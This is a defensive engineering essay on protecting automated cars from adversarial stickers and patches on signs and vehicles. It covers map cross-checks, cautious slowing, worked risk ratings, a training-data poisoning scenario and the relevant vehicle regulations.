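A map can supply the meaning of a sign, which LiDAR cannot. ENISA recommends comparing the signs a camera reads with a digital map stored in the car. If the map shows a stop sign that the camera misses, the car can prepare to stop anyway. If the camera reads 85 where the map has 35, the car can keep to the lower limit, which would have blocked the tape attack on the early Teslas.

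Always following the stricter source handles hidden signs and raised limits, but it leaves the car vulnerable to false stop signs and falsely lowered limits. Tests of commercial cars suggested that remembering signs has the same drawback, because the car has to detect a false sign only once. Maps also go out of date and may not include temporary signs at roadworks.

*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* predicts that detailed maps will make lane violations less likely at Level 3 and above, because the map already gives the car the shape of the road. The researchers did not test this and left sensor fusion to future work. Maps are a sensible defence, but there is little experimental evidence that they work against patches.

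### Slowing down when the sources disagree

When a map, a tracker and two sensors disagree, the car has to do something before it knows which is right. An emergency stop is rarely the best first response, since it endangers the traffic behind and gives an attacker an easy way to halt cars. The car can instead slow until it could stop within the distance d that its remaining sensors cover reliably:

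v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ d

Here v is the speed, t is the system's reaction time and a is the braking rate. With 20 metres of reliable view, a reaction time of half a second and gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared, the limit is about 21 miles per hour. Harder braking at 6 metres per second squared would allow about 29 miles per hour. If the disagreement persists, the car can pull over.

*AD²* suggests switching to a backup controller that parks the car safely, but leaves it to future work, and nobody has shown how well this works against patches. The paper's driving tests suggest that caution can make normal driving worse. Interfuser, which has a built-in safety controller, generally held up better under attack than Transfuser, which has none. But with no attack, Interfuser drove slowly, made unnecessary stops and ran out of time after 74% of the route, while Transfuser finished.

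### A sticker on a stop sign facing a driver-assistance car

Suppose a Level 2 car brakes for stop signs by itself while the driver watches the road, and somebody puts a sticker on a sign at a 30 mph junction.

- **Severity:** Severe, because a car that runs the sign could kill someone crossing its path. If the car only displayed signs on the dashboard, the impact would be much smaller.
- **Feasibility:** High, unless the maker can show that public patterns fail on its car. Only 2 of 30 combinations worked in the tests of commercial cars, but an attacker can rent the model and try several.
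- **Initial risk:** 5 out of 5.

The best defence combines a map of stop signs, a tracker that keeps a sign once it has accepted it, and a detector trained on mixed attacks. LiDAR cannot read the sign. Double masking is a poor choice because a large sticker leaves too little of the sign visible.

The map allows an earlier warning than the camera can give. In the road measurements behind the stop-sign simulations, the detector did not detect even a clean sign beyond 20 metres. At 30 miles per hour, a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react travels 34 metres before braking and then needs about 15 more to stop, so the car should warn the driver about 50 metres before the stop line if it has not begun to slow. If the driver does nothing, the car can start braking gently at 30 metres, and the driver can cancel this with the accelerator.

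Looking up a map adds almost no delay, and adversarial training adds none once the car is on the road. How often the driver gets a false warning depends on the map's accuracy. If the map wrongly shows a stop sign at one junction in 1,000 and the driver passes 20 junctions a day, the driver will get a false warning about every 50 days, sometimes with gentle braking.

With these measures in place, the attack works only if the map lacks the sign and the driver also misses it. An assessor could then rate the feasibility as low, which reduces the risk to 3, but only after testing the measures together against patches designed to defeat them. New and temporary signs remain exposed, and the map does not protect against false stop signs.

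### A patch on a vehicle ahead of a driverless car

In the second case, a Level 4 car follows a van that carries a patch, and no driver can take over.

- **Severity:** Severe, since the car could hit the van at speed. Controllability is in the worst class.
- **Feasibility:** Medium, the rating that Pavlitska and colleagues gave a sticker on a vehicle. Once in place, the patch can stay in view for the whole drive.
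- **Initial risk:** 4 out of 5.

This car needs an obstacle check that does not use the camera. LiDAR or radar should be able to trigger the brakes alone, outside any learned fusion, whenever it measures something solid in the planned path. Pavlitska and colleagues also list sensor fusion among the measures for high-risk threats, but a network that merges the sensors early would not keep this check independent of the camera. A second camera is a poor substitute because stripes easily confuse stereo depth. The camera model still needs adversarial training. A patch detector can be allowed to slow the car but should not trigger hard braking, because its false alarms are too frequent.

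The delay depends on how much confirmation the check requires. If LiDAR scans ten times a second and the car waits for an obstacle to appear in three scans in a row, the last two add 0.2 seconds, or 2.7 metres at 30 miles per hour. Acting on a single scan would be faster, but if one scan in 100,000 contained a false obstacle, the car would brake unnecessarily about every three hours. Waiting for three scans removes isolated errors but not those that last, such as errors caused by a cloud of spray.

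The remaining risk might fall to 3, though a road test would again be needed to confirm this. The Camry's emergency braking never activated before the car hit the boxes, so a maker cannot assume that a backup sensor will react. The check also cannot stop a pattern that steers the car to the wrong destination without causing a collision, as the screen on a leading car did in *Beyond Crash*. Comparing each turn with the planned route would address that more directly and add little delay.

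### What the rules require

UN Regulation 155 sets cybersecurity requirements for approving vehicles in the EU, Japan and other countries that apply it. The manufacturer must run a certified security management system, assess the risks to each vehicle type, take proportionate countermeasures, and monitor for attacks once the cars are in use. The regulation does not mention adversarial patches, but its list of threats includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. A sticker on a sign deceives a camera in much the same way, so the safer reading is that the risk assessment should cover it. A manufacturer could argue that stickers fall outside the regulation, because it defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components.

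ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI safety in road vehicles. Pavlitska and colleagues consider it the most comprehensive guidance on risks from machine learning and say it recommends redundancy, robustness testing and more varied training data. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, names adversarial weaknesses and requires developers to justify their safety claims rigorously. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, and neither sets a pass mark for resistance to patches.

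The EU AI Act applies to vehicles only indirectly. Article 2(2) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts products covered by EU vehicle-approval law from most of the duties for high-risk AI systems, although Pavlitska and colleagues present automated driving as a high-risk application under the Act. The exempted duties include Article 15's requirement for measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model err, such as adversarial patches. The European Commission must instead take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new approval rules for AI safety components. A carmaker's direct obligations therefore come from vehicle-approval rules, including Regulation 155.

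In the two worked cases, the monitoring duty may matter as much as the risk assessment. If a car saves its images whenever the map and camera disagree, investigators may be able to recognise a patch attack.

### Will attackers switch to another route?

If each access level is always matched with the same defence, attackers can predict where to find the weakest one. Under the usual reading of ISO/SAE 21434, the easiest attack path sets the risk, so making stickers harder to use does little to reduce it if an equally damaging path stays easy.

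ENISA describes an attack through the training data. An attacker puts up signs that look like stop signs but read "SHOP". Cars stop at them and report an anomaly, and the maker's staff label the signs as ones to ignore. After the next software update, a small change to a real stop sign could make cars drive through it. Careful checks of the reported anomalies could prevent this, but hardening the detector against patches would not, because the detector would be behaving as its developers had trained it to.

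The maker should use the access levels to divide the work of defence, but every route needs some protection, and the risk assessment has to be repeated after each change. Checks that work regardless of what caused an error are especially valuable. A map can reveal a stop sign hidden by a sticker, a film on the lens or a blurred image, and an independent obstacle sensor can stop the car in all three cases.

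A defence that makes attackers switch methods is useful only if the new method is harder or does less damage. ENISA rates the potential to spread harm as low for an altered sign but high for a remote break-in, which could reach a whole fleet. A carmaker that hardened its cameras but neglected its network could therefore make the worst outcome more likely. Carmakers should secure the network and the update system first, even though a sticker attack is easier to carry out.
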